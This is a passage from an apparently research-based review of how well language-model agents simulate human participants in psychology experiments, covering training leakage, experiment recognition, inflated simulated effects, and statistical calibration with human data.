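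Agents that read the name "conformity experiment" may also have treated it as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this by giving the experiment a wrong name and seeing whether agents behave as that name implies, but has not yet done so.

The results also count against the assumption that a model will reproduce any finding in its training texts. Asch's line experiment is famous, yet agents did not conform to the group when the prompt did not mention the experiment. Bose did not ask the agents whether they recognised it, but the auditors' models identified most conformity studies when asked. Bose also found no sunk-cost effect, the well-known tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it, even when the prompt named the effect.

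#### Conformity in newer models

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) did find conformity without naming the experiment. The researchers tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word. They first had each model fill each gap 100 times to see which words it used on its own. The model then chose between two of the candidate words, with two others as fillers, both alone and after reading that all the other participants had picked the word it chose less often.

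When the group chose a word that the model sometimes used anyway, the model chose it 22 percentage points more often with one other participant and 49 points more often with ten. The increase with ten ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the group chose a word that the model had never used, the increase with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was somewhat close, and zero if it was far.

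These results are compatible with Bose's. In both studies, agents ignored a group that was plainly wrong. They followed others mainly when more than one answer was reasonable, which is when other people's choices are useful information. Asch's famous finding was that people sometimes follow a group even when they can see it is wrong, and neither study found this in agents unless the prompt named the experiment. The pattern is also hard to explain as models repeating Asch's result, because they should then have conformed to the clearly wrong words too.

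### Reversed predictions

Disguising an experiment may fail if the model can still recognise its structure. For example, Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing names with unusual symbols would hide a coordination game. Researchers can also leave the situation recognisable but change a detail that should reverse the outcome. A model that relies on the familiar version will then give the wrong answer.

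In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to moral judgements. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 published scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed their meaning by altering only a few words, or even a single letter. The table shows average ratings for four of them. Positive numbers mean that the act was judged moral, and negative numbers that it was judged immoral.

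| Original act | Changed detail | People: original | People: changed | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Closing a lift before an elderly neighbour gets in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | 2.56 | −0.32 | 3.70 | 3.81 |
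| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | Taking his hand | −2.30 | −1.16 | −3.94 | −2.59 |

In the first three cases, people's ratings changed and the model's hardly did. Anyone who had tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model judged these acts much as people do. In the fourth case, the model's rating changed slightly more than the human one. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may well respond to details such as the mosquito in the lift, but the method is just as useful for testing them.

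Sherif's 1953 camp suggests a suitable reversal for group conflict. Boys there who had already made friends stayed friendly during the competition. A simulation could keep the famous tournament and prizes but give the agents friends on the other side. A model that follows the well-known story would still produce raids. Chen's reversed histories, in which an agent's own group favoured outsiders, were a similar test.

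Passing such a test is evidence that agents respond to the details of the situation, but it does not establish that they respond for the same reasons people do. Researchers also still need to test human participants to confirm that the changed detail has the expected effect. For example, Sherif's team ran the 1953 camp only once.

### New experiments and old texts

Barrie and Törnberg also consider inventing a game that no model could have encountered. The researcher would need a new prediction about human behaviour that is worth testing, and would then have to show that people and agents both behave as predicted. The human results must not be public when developers collect the model's training texts. Success would be strong evidence that the agents were not recalling a particular finding, but the test requires the human experiment that many researchers hope to avoid by using a simulation.

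The auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that asking a modern model to pretend it is living in the past does not reliably exclude later knowledge. They describe Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930. Sherif, Asch and Tajfel did their experiments later, so a properly filtered model should contain no account of them.

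These models are small, and Yakura and colleagues kept their experiment with Talkie short partly because Talkie is less able than current models to stay coherent in a long conversation. That is a serious drawback for simulating a quarrel or three days in a town. A deeper limitation is that nineteenth-century novels, newspapers and histories are full of feuds, rivalries and reconciliations, so a model could learn from them that rivals become hostile without having read any psychology. Using only old texts can rule out copying from the experiment, but the model may still be predicting conflict from descriptions of it.

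### Whether recognition invalidates a result

Human participants also try to work out what an experiment is about. The auditors cite a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Barrie and Törnberg cite research by Carter and Irons in which economics students were more likely than others to behave as economic theory predicts. Barrie and Törnberg call this a human form of data leakage. If recognizing what is being tested were enough to invalidate a result, much of experimental psychology would also be in doubt.

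However, people who know the hypothesis do not always act on it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) summarises a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects of the treatments. It also describes a framework by Corneille and Lush that separates knowing the hypothesis from wanting to comply with it and being able to. For example, someone may guess that a study is about prejudice but not want to appear prejudiced.

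Models may meet all three conditions more easily than people do. They can often identify the experiment, developers train them to respond as users seem to want, and their training texts may describe the published result in detail. After an experiment with people, the researcher can usually ask participants what they thought it was about and compare those who guessed with those who did not. A thousand agents running on one model share the same training, so there may be no uninformed group. The researcher has to create a comparison group by disguising the experiment or using a model with different training texts.

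Hiding the experiment's design from agents can also distort the results. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model which feature of the situation the researcher is varying at random, and over what range. If an agent is told only that its town has very few jobs, the model may write as if the town also had high crime and a weak police force, and those assumptions could cause any extra hostility. If the prompt states that the researcher set the number of jobs at random, the model should be less likely to infer anything else from it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) notes that human participants fill in missing details too, so the problem is not unique to models, though models and people may fill them in differently.

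The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because a prompt can explain that the number of jobs is random without naming realistic group conflict theory or hinting that scarcity should cause hostility. A model may still infer the theory, so it would be sensible to run the simulation with and without the explanation. Bose's results suggest that the prompt should not name the experiment, since doing so changed gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate from 0 to 83 per cent.

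How much the agents' behaviour changes between the recognisable and disguised versions is more informative than whether the model can name the experiment. If agents behave the same in both versions, and the disguise is good, recall of the experiment is an unlikely explanation, even if the model can identify it when asked. If the result appears only in the recognisable version, it cannot be used as evidence about people. Statistical methods that combine simulated and human responses formally require that there be no leakage, but any researcher can run this comparison with a few extra prompts.

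Recognition also matters for claims about agents, though in a different way. A company's purchasing agents will have been trained on the same textbooks as the agents in a simulation, so their knowledge of psychology is part of what the company needs to test. But messages from real suppliers won't mention a study of scarcity, and behaviour that appears only when the prompt looks like an experiment may never appear in real purchasing.

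## How often simulated participants reproduce human experiments

A researcher who has removed steering instructions and disguised the experiment still has to decide how much to trust the result. Several teams have run simulated participants through published human experiments and counted how often the results agree. Their comparisons cover more than 200 experiments, and in most of them individual respondents read a text and answer questions about it.

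### 156 experiments in psychology and management

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 published experiments in which people read about an invented situation, often at work, and then made a judgement or a choice. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects (the overall differences a treatment makes) but only 47 per cent of the interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

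Theories of conflict often have to include interaction effects, because the effect of competition or anger can depend on the situation, as it did for the friendly boys at Sherif's 1953 camp and the vulnerable parties in Friedman's online disputes. A model that predicts main effects correctly could still be wrong about exceptions like these.

In 2025 the team published a final version that covered 156 experiments and added two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These two models also played the disputants in most of the AgentMediation runs. The three models reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of main effects, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. But when the human experiment had found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases.

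The team also added explanations to the experimental materials where a model struggled with a concept familiar to people. This is sensible, since experimenters clarify instructions for people too, but it may have raised the agreement above what a researcher could expect from a new experiment, where nobody knows the human result yet.

Agreement was much lower on race, gender and other socially sensitive topics. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite figures showing that the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent. Li Ning, who led the Tsinghua team, attributes this to developers' safeguards, because the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. This problem may not affect a simulated quarrel over a sports jersey, but it probably would affect a simulation of conflict between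 ethnic groups.

### What a positive result is worth

These rates allow us to calculate how much a researcher learns from a simulation. Let *p* be the probability, before the simulation, that people show the effect. Let *h* be the share of real effects that the simulation reproduces, and *f* the share of absent effects for which it gives a positive result anyway. After a positive result, the probability that people show the effect is

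*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the effect is as likely as not beforehand, *p* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *h*/(*h* + *f*). With the highest published figures, this gives 0.81/(0.81 + 0.83), or about 49 per cent, which is almost the same as the 50 per cent the researcher started with.

The 81 and 83 per cent rates may come from different models, but the 2024 version gives both rates for GPT-4. GPT-4 produced a significant result for 76 per cent of the effects found in people and 71.6 per cent of those absent in people. Starting from even odds, the probability that an effect exists in people after a positive simulated result is therefore 0.76/(0.76 + 0.716), or 51 per cent. Even the most favourable combination of rates in the final version, 81 and 68 per cent, gives 54 per cent.

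The next table keeps GPT-4's success rate of 76 per cent and even prior odds, and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Probability that the effect is real after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 71.6% (GPT-4) | 51% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 19% | 80% |
| 8.4% | 90% |
| 5% | 94% |

A positive result from a simulation would be reasonably informative only if the false-positive rate fell below about 20 per cent. A positive result from a human experiment with the conventional 5 per cent false-positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would raise the probability that the effect is real to 94 per cent. Finding no effect in the simulation is hardly more useful, since with GPT-4's rates it lowers that probability only to about 46 per cent.

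This calculation may be too harsh, because theories usually predict the direction of an effect. If GPT-4's false positives were equally likely to point either way, only half would agree with the theory, and a result in the predicted direction would raise the probability to 68 per cent, which would be useful but modest evidence. But the false positives probably favour the prediction, because the wording of a scenario often hints at what the experimenter expects.

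The calculation also assumes that the published human results are correct, but many do not replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, researchers repeated studies with new participants and found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims, or 55 per cent. Even odds are therefore a fair starting point for a published claim, and a model could match every published result and still be wrong about people nearly half the time. Some of the human null results may also be wrong, if the original study was too small to detect a real effect.

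### Predicting which effects are larger

Another large comparison looks much more favourable to simulation. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The simulated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 human participants. GPT-4 predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did.

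The published version also provides some of the best evidence against training leakage. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model cannot simply have been recalling their results. Hullman and colleagues note that in a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only this study tested the models on new scenarios.

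A simulation's results can correlate highly with those of real experiments and still include many false positives, because correlation ignores the overall size of the effects. Suppose three treatments change people's attitudes by 0, 1 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts changes of 2, 4 and 11. The correlation is above 0.99, but the simulation predicts an effect for the treatment that has none and exaggerates the other two. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the 70 experiments.

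Such a simulation can help a researcher choose which of five reconciliation exercises to try first, but it cannot establish that any of them works. Its ranking may also be less reliable for other sets of experiments. The correlations between simulated and human results were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those for experts' forecasts. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation at roughly 0.5 for the experiments in Cui's collection.

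### Rebuilding whole experiments

Counting significant results has the drawback that a p-value of 0.049 counts as an effect and one of 0.051 does not. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, use probabilities instead. Their program reconstructs an experiment from the published paper, including its instructions, conditions and statistical tests, and puts agents through it. From the human data, it calculates the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent. It does the same with the agents' data, then calculates the probability that the two agree:

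agreement = P₊(people)P₊(agents) + P₋(people)P₋(agents) + P₀(people)P₀(agents).

For example, the human data might give a probability of 0.95 for a positive effect and 0.05 for none, while the agents' data give 0.60 for a positive effect, 0.10 for a negative one and 0.30 for none. The agreement is then (0.95 × 0.60) + (0 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.30), or about 0.59.

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), the same team applied this method to 12 studies, one of them a minimal-group experiment. They scored only findings that later human research supports, which reduces the problem of unreliable published results. They used four kinds of prompt to test ten models, including GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

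The best combination, GPT-5 Nano with a life story for each agent, had an average agreement of 0.59. In half of the comparisons where people had shown an effect, the agents showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were still less than half or more than twice the human size. Overestimates were more common than underestimates. One underestimate came from a study in which students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, by 1.71 points on average. The typical gap among agents was 0.63.

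Describing the participants in more detail did not solve the problem. Adding characteristics such as age and occupation raised the average agreement by 0.034. Adding a life story as well improved agreement for some findings and reduced it for others, making no difference on average.

The 50 per cent success rate is well below the 76 per cent that GPT-4 achieved in Cui's comparison. Many of the models here are small, inexpensive versions, and the tasks include strategic games, where most of the agents did badly. The benchmark concentrates on effects that exist, so it provides little evidence about false positives. With a 50 per cent success rate, a positive result counts in favour of an effect only if the false-positive rate is below 50 per cent.

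Some disagreement may also come from reconstructing the studies, since papers often omit details of what participants saw. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), 12 social scientists rebuilt studies they already knew. The software flagged 98 details as missing, unclear or conflicting, about eight per researcher. The social scientists found the software useful for understanding and piloting studies, but stressed that simulated results cannot replace human evidence.

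### Results from current models

Recent models have not removed the errors in size. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, compared GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with published experiments from psychology and management journals. They measured effects by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages in two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

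*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*s*.

Across 25 effects from eight studies, the average error of these models ranged from 1.25 to 3.90. The median effect in the replication project's original studies was a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, so even the smallest average error was more than twice the size of that effect.

Ye and colleagues then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate the spread of human answers. Few published experiments include individual responses, so the team edited answers generated by language models until their averages, standard deviations and treatment effects matched the published human figures. They used 63 experiments for training and tested the resulting model, Chiron, on 15 others. Its average error was 0.22, and it predicted the right direction in 90.5 per cent of 42 comparisons.

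This is a large improvement, and it suggests that language models' exaggeration is avoidable. The edited answers match the published averages and spreads, but these do not determine which person gives which combination of answers, which limits their use for testing a theory of conflict. A test of moral emotions depends on whether the angriest participants are the ones who refuse to settle, and a simulated sample could have the right average anger and the right number of refusals even if they were not.

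An ordinary model can also come close to human effect sizes in some settings. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared models with 522 people who had judged the accuracy of political headlines. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemma 2, a much smaller model. There was no gap for Llama 3.2, which is smaller still.

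Some participants also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. After allowing for other factors, the label accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2 per cent in GPT-5.2's and 16.8 per cent in Llama's. A researcher who used only Llama would have concluded that political loyalty has no effect on ratings and that the label has a large one.

GPT-5.2's success may be partly due to the prompts. Hoq and Weninger generated a rating for each real participant and headline, using prompts that gave the participant's political affiliation and sometimes their age, gender and education. The prompts therefore contained some of the variety found in the human sample. Ye and colleagues' method has a model answer the same prompt repeatedly, so it depends much more on the model to produce that variety.

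### Why simulated effects are too large

Cohen's *d* can be too large because the difference between the conditions is too large or because the answers vary too little. Too little variation can by itself produce both inflated effects and false positives.

In an invented example, 50 people read about an insult and 50 read a neutral text. They then rate their hostility from 1 to 7, and the averages differ by 0.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.33 and the difference is not significant. Simulated participants might show the same difference but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, which would make *d* 1.0 and the difference highly significant. Even a difference of 0.2 points, which might come from an accident of wording, would just reach significance in the simulated sample.

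Li Ning offers a similar explanation for the Tsinghua results. Distractions and stray thoughts affect people's answers, while calling a model repeatedly is essentially asking the same participant again. In the GPT-4 comparison, only 19 per cent of the simulated confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of the simulated effects were above the original study's confidence interval.

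Training after the initial text-prediction stage probably contributes to the lack of variety in models' answers. Developers train models to give answers that people rate as helpful and acceptable, which favours common answers over unusual ones. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces variety. But *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, credits instruction tuning, one form of this training, with helping models reproduce the outcomes of hypothesis tests in human studies. A researcher who picks the model that reproduces the largest number of statistically significant effects may therefore choose one whose answers vary too little.

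In the replication project, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeated ones. So a simulation that exaggerates the original effect is probably even further from what a careful new experiment would find.

### Exaggeration and uniformity in group conflict

Inflated effects can make a weak cause look strong. In Gaertner and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between feeling like one group and bias was only −0.18. If simulated participants produced a correlation of −0.6, shared identity would seem to explain much of the bias instead of a small part of it. Inflated effects could also lead researchers to recruit too few people for a human experiment. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect requires about 17 people per condition if *d* is 1.0, but about 140 if it is 0.33.

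Reduced variety among simulated participants matters because a few unusually hostile people can start a conflict between groups. Suppose that hostility averages 3 on an open-ended scale and that anyone above 6 will start a fight. If human scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 2.3 per cent of people exceed 6, so a group of twelve has a 24 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. If simulated participants have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, practically none exceed 6 and a fight almost never starts. If an insult then raised everyone's hostility by 4 points, nearly all the simulated participants would attack at once, while some humans would hold back and could calm the others.

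The descriptions in prompts can make groups artificially uniform in another way. Hullman and colleagues review a study in which models answered as members of particular demographic groups. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders expect of a group than to what its members say about themselves. Agents in a simulated group conflict might then behave according to the other side's stereotype of them from the start, even though realistic group conflict theory treats unflattering stereotypes as a result of competition.

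Models are also less consistent when they play people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a political conservative who favours immigration. People with such views may be well placed to mediate between two groups, so a simulation that fails to reproduce them could overestimate how divided the groups are.

### From single respondents to interacting groups

Errors in individual answers may be harmless in a survey but grow when agents respond to one another. Suppose that people and agents play a game in which players repeatedly contribute to a common fund, and both groups start by giving half of their money. A comparison of first moves would show no difference. In each later round, people contribute 85 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, while agents contribute 105 per cent. In the second round, people give 42.5 per cent of their money and agents 52.5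 per cent. By the tenth, people give 12 per cent and agents 78 per cent.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found that agents resembled people only at the start of a game. Contributions to a common fund were equivalent to the human average for eight of eleven models in the first round and for none in the last. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other, people usually cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. None of the twelve models fell in this range. Most cooperated almost all the time, and two hardly ever did.

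The study also tested punishment, which is closer to conflict. After each round, agents could pay to reduce another agent's earnings. In the comparison experiment with humans, this option raised contributions, presumably because people wanted to avoid punishment. Among agents, it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53 per cent of the money each agent had. The falls tended to be largest for the models whose agents spent the most on punishment. A researcher using these agents to study how groups enforce their rules could get the direction of the effect wrong.

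Bargaining agents also gave little weight to what they would receive by refusing an offer. In one version of the ultimatum game, a player who refused received 40 points, so it made sense to refuse anything less. Only one model did so reliably, and another, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. In a dispute, this would be like accepting a poor settlement despite having a much better alternative.

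These were open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may respond better to incentives. The results also depended on the format of the prompt. When the researcher reversed the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* examined longer and freer interaction. The researchers analysed 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players describe what their characters do in a shared adventure. They then had agents play seven games with the same characters, opening scene and turn order as particular human games. The games had five to seven players and lasted 69 to 502 turns. By measures calculated from the text, the agents were less creative and more cohesive than the human groups, and giving them simple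 persona descriptions did not make them match the human groups.

Seven games are too few for firm conclusions, and the players are mostly companions on an adventure, not rivals. But too much cohesion would be a serious fault in a study of conflict, because researchers cannot observe how disagreement splits a group if its members seldom disagree. Researchers also cannot assume that agents are always too harmonious and correct for that, because the agents in the jersey dispute wrote more angrily than people did.

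## Combining simulated responses with human data

To correct for agents' errors, a researcher first has to measure them, which takes responses from people to the same material. In an analysis from February 2026, Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using people and agents together:

- In validate-then-simulate, researchers show that agents match people in one setting, then use agents alone in related settings.
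- In simulate-then-validate, they try out many possible studies on agents and repeat the most promising ones with people.
- In statistical calibration, they have people and agents respond to the same cases, measure the agents' average error, and use it to correct an estimate from a much larger number of simulated cases.

### When agents could simply replace people

Validate-then-simulate promises the largest savings, because the researcher stops paying participants once the agents have been shown to match them. Xie and colleagues found that agents reproduced the main effects of experiments with trust games, and argued that researchers could use agents to study human trust more broadly. By the same reasoning, someone whose agents settled the jersey dispute as often as people do might then simulate quarrels over inheritances.

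Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, worked out when this kind of substitution is safe. One condition is that there is no training leakage. If the model's training data included the cases used for the check but not the new ones, the check will overstate its accuracy on the new ones. Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training does not solve this. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to disregard anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330.

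Researchers can avoid the problem by using a model with fixed, published weights and running the human study after its release. They can also list every version of the situation they want to study and choose at random which ones to test on people. With ten causes of dispute, five relationships and four sums of money, there are 200 versions, and people might play 40 of them. The agents' accuracy on those 40 is a fair estimate of their accuracy on all 200, but not on disputes outside the list. The estimate is fair even if the model has memorised some versions, because a random draw will, on average, include them in the same proportion as the full list.

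The other condition is that the model's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Suppose *Z* is 1 for cases that receive a treatment and 0 for the rest, and a researcher estimates the treatment's effect on an outcome *Y* with the regression

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*Z* + η.

If the researcher replaces each human outcome with a simulated one that is off by an error ε, the estimated effect becomes

β₁ + Cov(*Z*, ε)/Var(*Z*) = β₁ + (average error when *Z* = 1 − average error when *Z* = 0).

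Agents that overstate everyone's hostility by two points would still give the right effect, because the error is the same in both conditions and cancels out. Much smaller errors bias the estimate if they differ between conditions. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model predicted a yes-or-no answer with 90 per cent accuracy. A regression using its predictions gave an effect that was wrong by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

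An invented example shows how this can happen. People play 100 disputes with a mediator and 100 without, and agents predict the result of each. The agents predict 90 of the 100 results correctly in each condition.

| | Settled by people | Agents wrongly predict a settlement | Agents wrongly predict a failure | Settled according to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a mediator | 60 | 8 | 2 | 66 |
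| Without a mediator | 40 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

The ten errors cancel out when there is no mediator, but most of them raise the settlement rate when there is one, so the mediator seems to add 26 points instead of 20. Running more simulations would narrow the interval around this wrong estimate. With 10,000 simulated disputes in each condition and the same pattern of errors, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 24.7 to 27.3, which excludes the true value of 20.

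Even if a model's settlement rates are always within 5 percentage points of the human ones, its estimate of the difference between two conditions can be off by 10. Ludwig and colleagues prove that simulated responses can safely replace human ones for every possible question only if the model makes no errors. For a particular question, the errors might cancel, but checking this requires knowing the human effect, which makes the substitute unnecessary. Better prompts and further training can make agents more like people, but they don't show that the remaining errors are the same in both conditions.

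### Choosing what to test with people

Simulate-then-validate does not have to meet these conditions because the evidence comes from the human study. A misleading simulation wastes time and money but does not become a finding about people. In 2023, Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues suggested that simulated participants could at least generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm with people.

How much effort this saves depends on how well the simulation distinguishes ideas that work from ideas that don't. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for calming a dispute, of which 10 work on people. At the rates found for GPT-4 in Cui's comparison, the simulation would show an effect for about 8 of the ideas that work and 64 of those that don't. The researcher would still have about 72 studies to run and would have discarded two of the ten good ideas.

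Ranking the ideas by the size of their simulated effects may work better than using a cutoff, though Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarse. They describe a study by Manning and colleagues in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two they got wrong were among the smaller effects, and most effects in social science are small. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report which simulations led to each human study, so that others can learn how reliable the rankings are.

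Some uses do not require agents to answer as people would. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), 50 simulated participants reason through a draft study, and another step looks for questions that they interpret differently. If some take "Did the other side treat you fairly?" to be about the refund and others take it to be about rudeness, the question is ambiguous, even if the participants are unrealistic. The simulations produced more and better new criticisms than human pilot studies did. A researcher who wants to measure anger in a dispute could use this check to improve the questionnaire before paying anyone to fill it in.

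### The calibrated estimate

Calibration uses agents in the estimate itself. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) give several versions for experiments. The simplest is

calibrated effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect in a matched sample − simulated effect in the matched sample).

In a hypothetical example, researchers want to know whether disputants settle more often if the mediator first meets each side privately. They simulate 5,000 disputes, half of them with private meetings. They also recruit 200 pairs of people and give half of them private meetings. For each human pair, they run a pair of agents with the same roles, priorities and personal descriptions, in the same condition.

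| | Settled with private meetings | Settled without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, 5,000 disputes | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Agents, 200 matched disputes | 79% | 51% | 28 points |
| People, 200 matched disputes | 62% | 52% | 10 points |

In the matched disputes, the effect was 18 points larger among the agents than among the human participants. The calibrated effect is therefore 30 + (10 − 28) = 12 points.

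We can also write the same sum as 10 + (30 − 28) to show more clearly what the agents contribute. Their contribution depends only on the difference between the two simulated effects, so effects of 60 and 58 points would also give 12. Here, private meetings helped agents slightly less in the matched disputes than in the large sample. If people and agents tend to find the same disputes difficult, the human result of 10 is probably a little low as well, and the formula raises it by 2.

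This adjustment is only as good as the link between agents and people, so the better versions of the method give it a weight *w*:

calibrated effect = 10 + *w*(30 − 28).

A weight of 0 leaves out the agents' responses, and a weight of 1 gives the simple formula. The software uses one part of the human sample to estimate the best weight and another to calculate the effect.

The matched and simulated disputes must come from the same population. If the human pairs are students arguing over a deposit and the 5,000 simulated pairs are farmers arguing over sheep, the difference between 28 and 30 reflects the different populations, not chance in the human sample. The model also must not have learned from the matched human disputes. If it had memorised their outcomes, the agents would reproduce the human effect of 10 points in those disputes but still exaggerate it in the others. The simple formula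 would then give 30 + (10 − 10) = 30, leaving the exaggeration uncorrected. Researchers should therefore collect new human data or use data that no developer could have obtained.

Calibration also makes it less tempting to try prompts until one gives the desired result. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts, and then related the labels to share prices. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship depended on the model and prompt. With calibration, the researcher measures and removes the error of whichever prompt was used, so all prompts can be used to estimate the same human quantity, although a poor prompt makes the estimate less precise.

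The correction applies only to outcomes that the researcher has measured in people. In the example, the researchers could calibrate the effect of private meetings on anger only if they had also measured anger in the 200 human pairs. The calibrated estimate is right on average over many studies, but it can be wrong in any one of them. If the 200 pairs are unusual in ways the agents do not reflect, the estimate will be off.

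### How much the simulations add

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for how many human cases a calibrated study needs. With *n* human cases, *N* simulated ones and the best weight, the variance of an estimated average is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)),

where σ² is the variance of the human outcomes and *r* is the correlation between what people did and what the matching agents did. The agents account for a share *r*² of the differences between people. Thousands of cheap simulations can average out that share of the chance variation, but only more people can average out the rest. When *N* is very large, the expression shrinks to σ²(1 − *r*²)/*n*, so 100 human cases are worth about 100/(1 − *r*²).

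The table compares the best weight with the simple formula, assuming unlimited simulations and agents whose outcomes vary as much as people's.

| Correlation *r* | Value of 100 human cases, simple formula | Value of 100 human cases, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, the simple formula gives a less precise estimate than the human data alone, because it adds more noise than it removes. Using the best weight avoids this, but the gain in precision is small unless the correlation is high.

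In an experiment, *r* is the correlation within each condition. To calibrate the effect of private meetings, agents would have to predict which pairs settle, both among those that had such meetings and among those that did not. Hewitt and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 is different from *r* because it is between simulated and real effects. A model may predict which treatments work best on average without being able to predict which individuals will respond.

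On their own, the data from the 200 human pairs in the example give an effect of 10 points with a margin of error of about 14. Calibration would reduce the margin to about 13 points at *r* = 0.3 and 10 points at *r* = 0.7. Only the higher correlation would let the researchers conclude that private meetings help.

Gains in practice have been closer to the lower figure. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed treating human responses as the standard and model predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and achieved the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14 per cent in two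 social surveys.

Better models should raise these figures, but only up to a point. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that variation from a description of who they are. Such a description may also be too little to predict the outcome of a quarrel, which can depend on one badly chosen word.

Researchers still need human participants even when the predictions are good. Van Loon and Kanopka give an example with invented data, in which the predictions correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Each human response costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent, so a budget of $5,000 would cover 1,000 people if none of it went to simulations. Their software instead recommends spending 97 per cent of the budget on 970 people and simulating 7,500 further cases, which reduces the standard error by 28 per cent.

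### Pairs and groups as the unit

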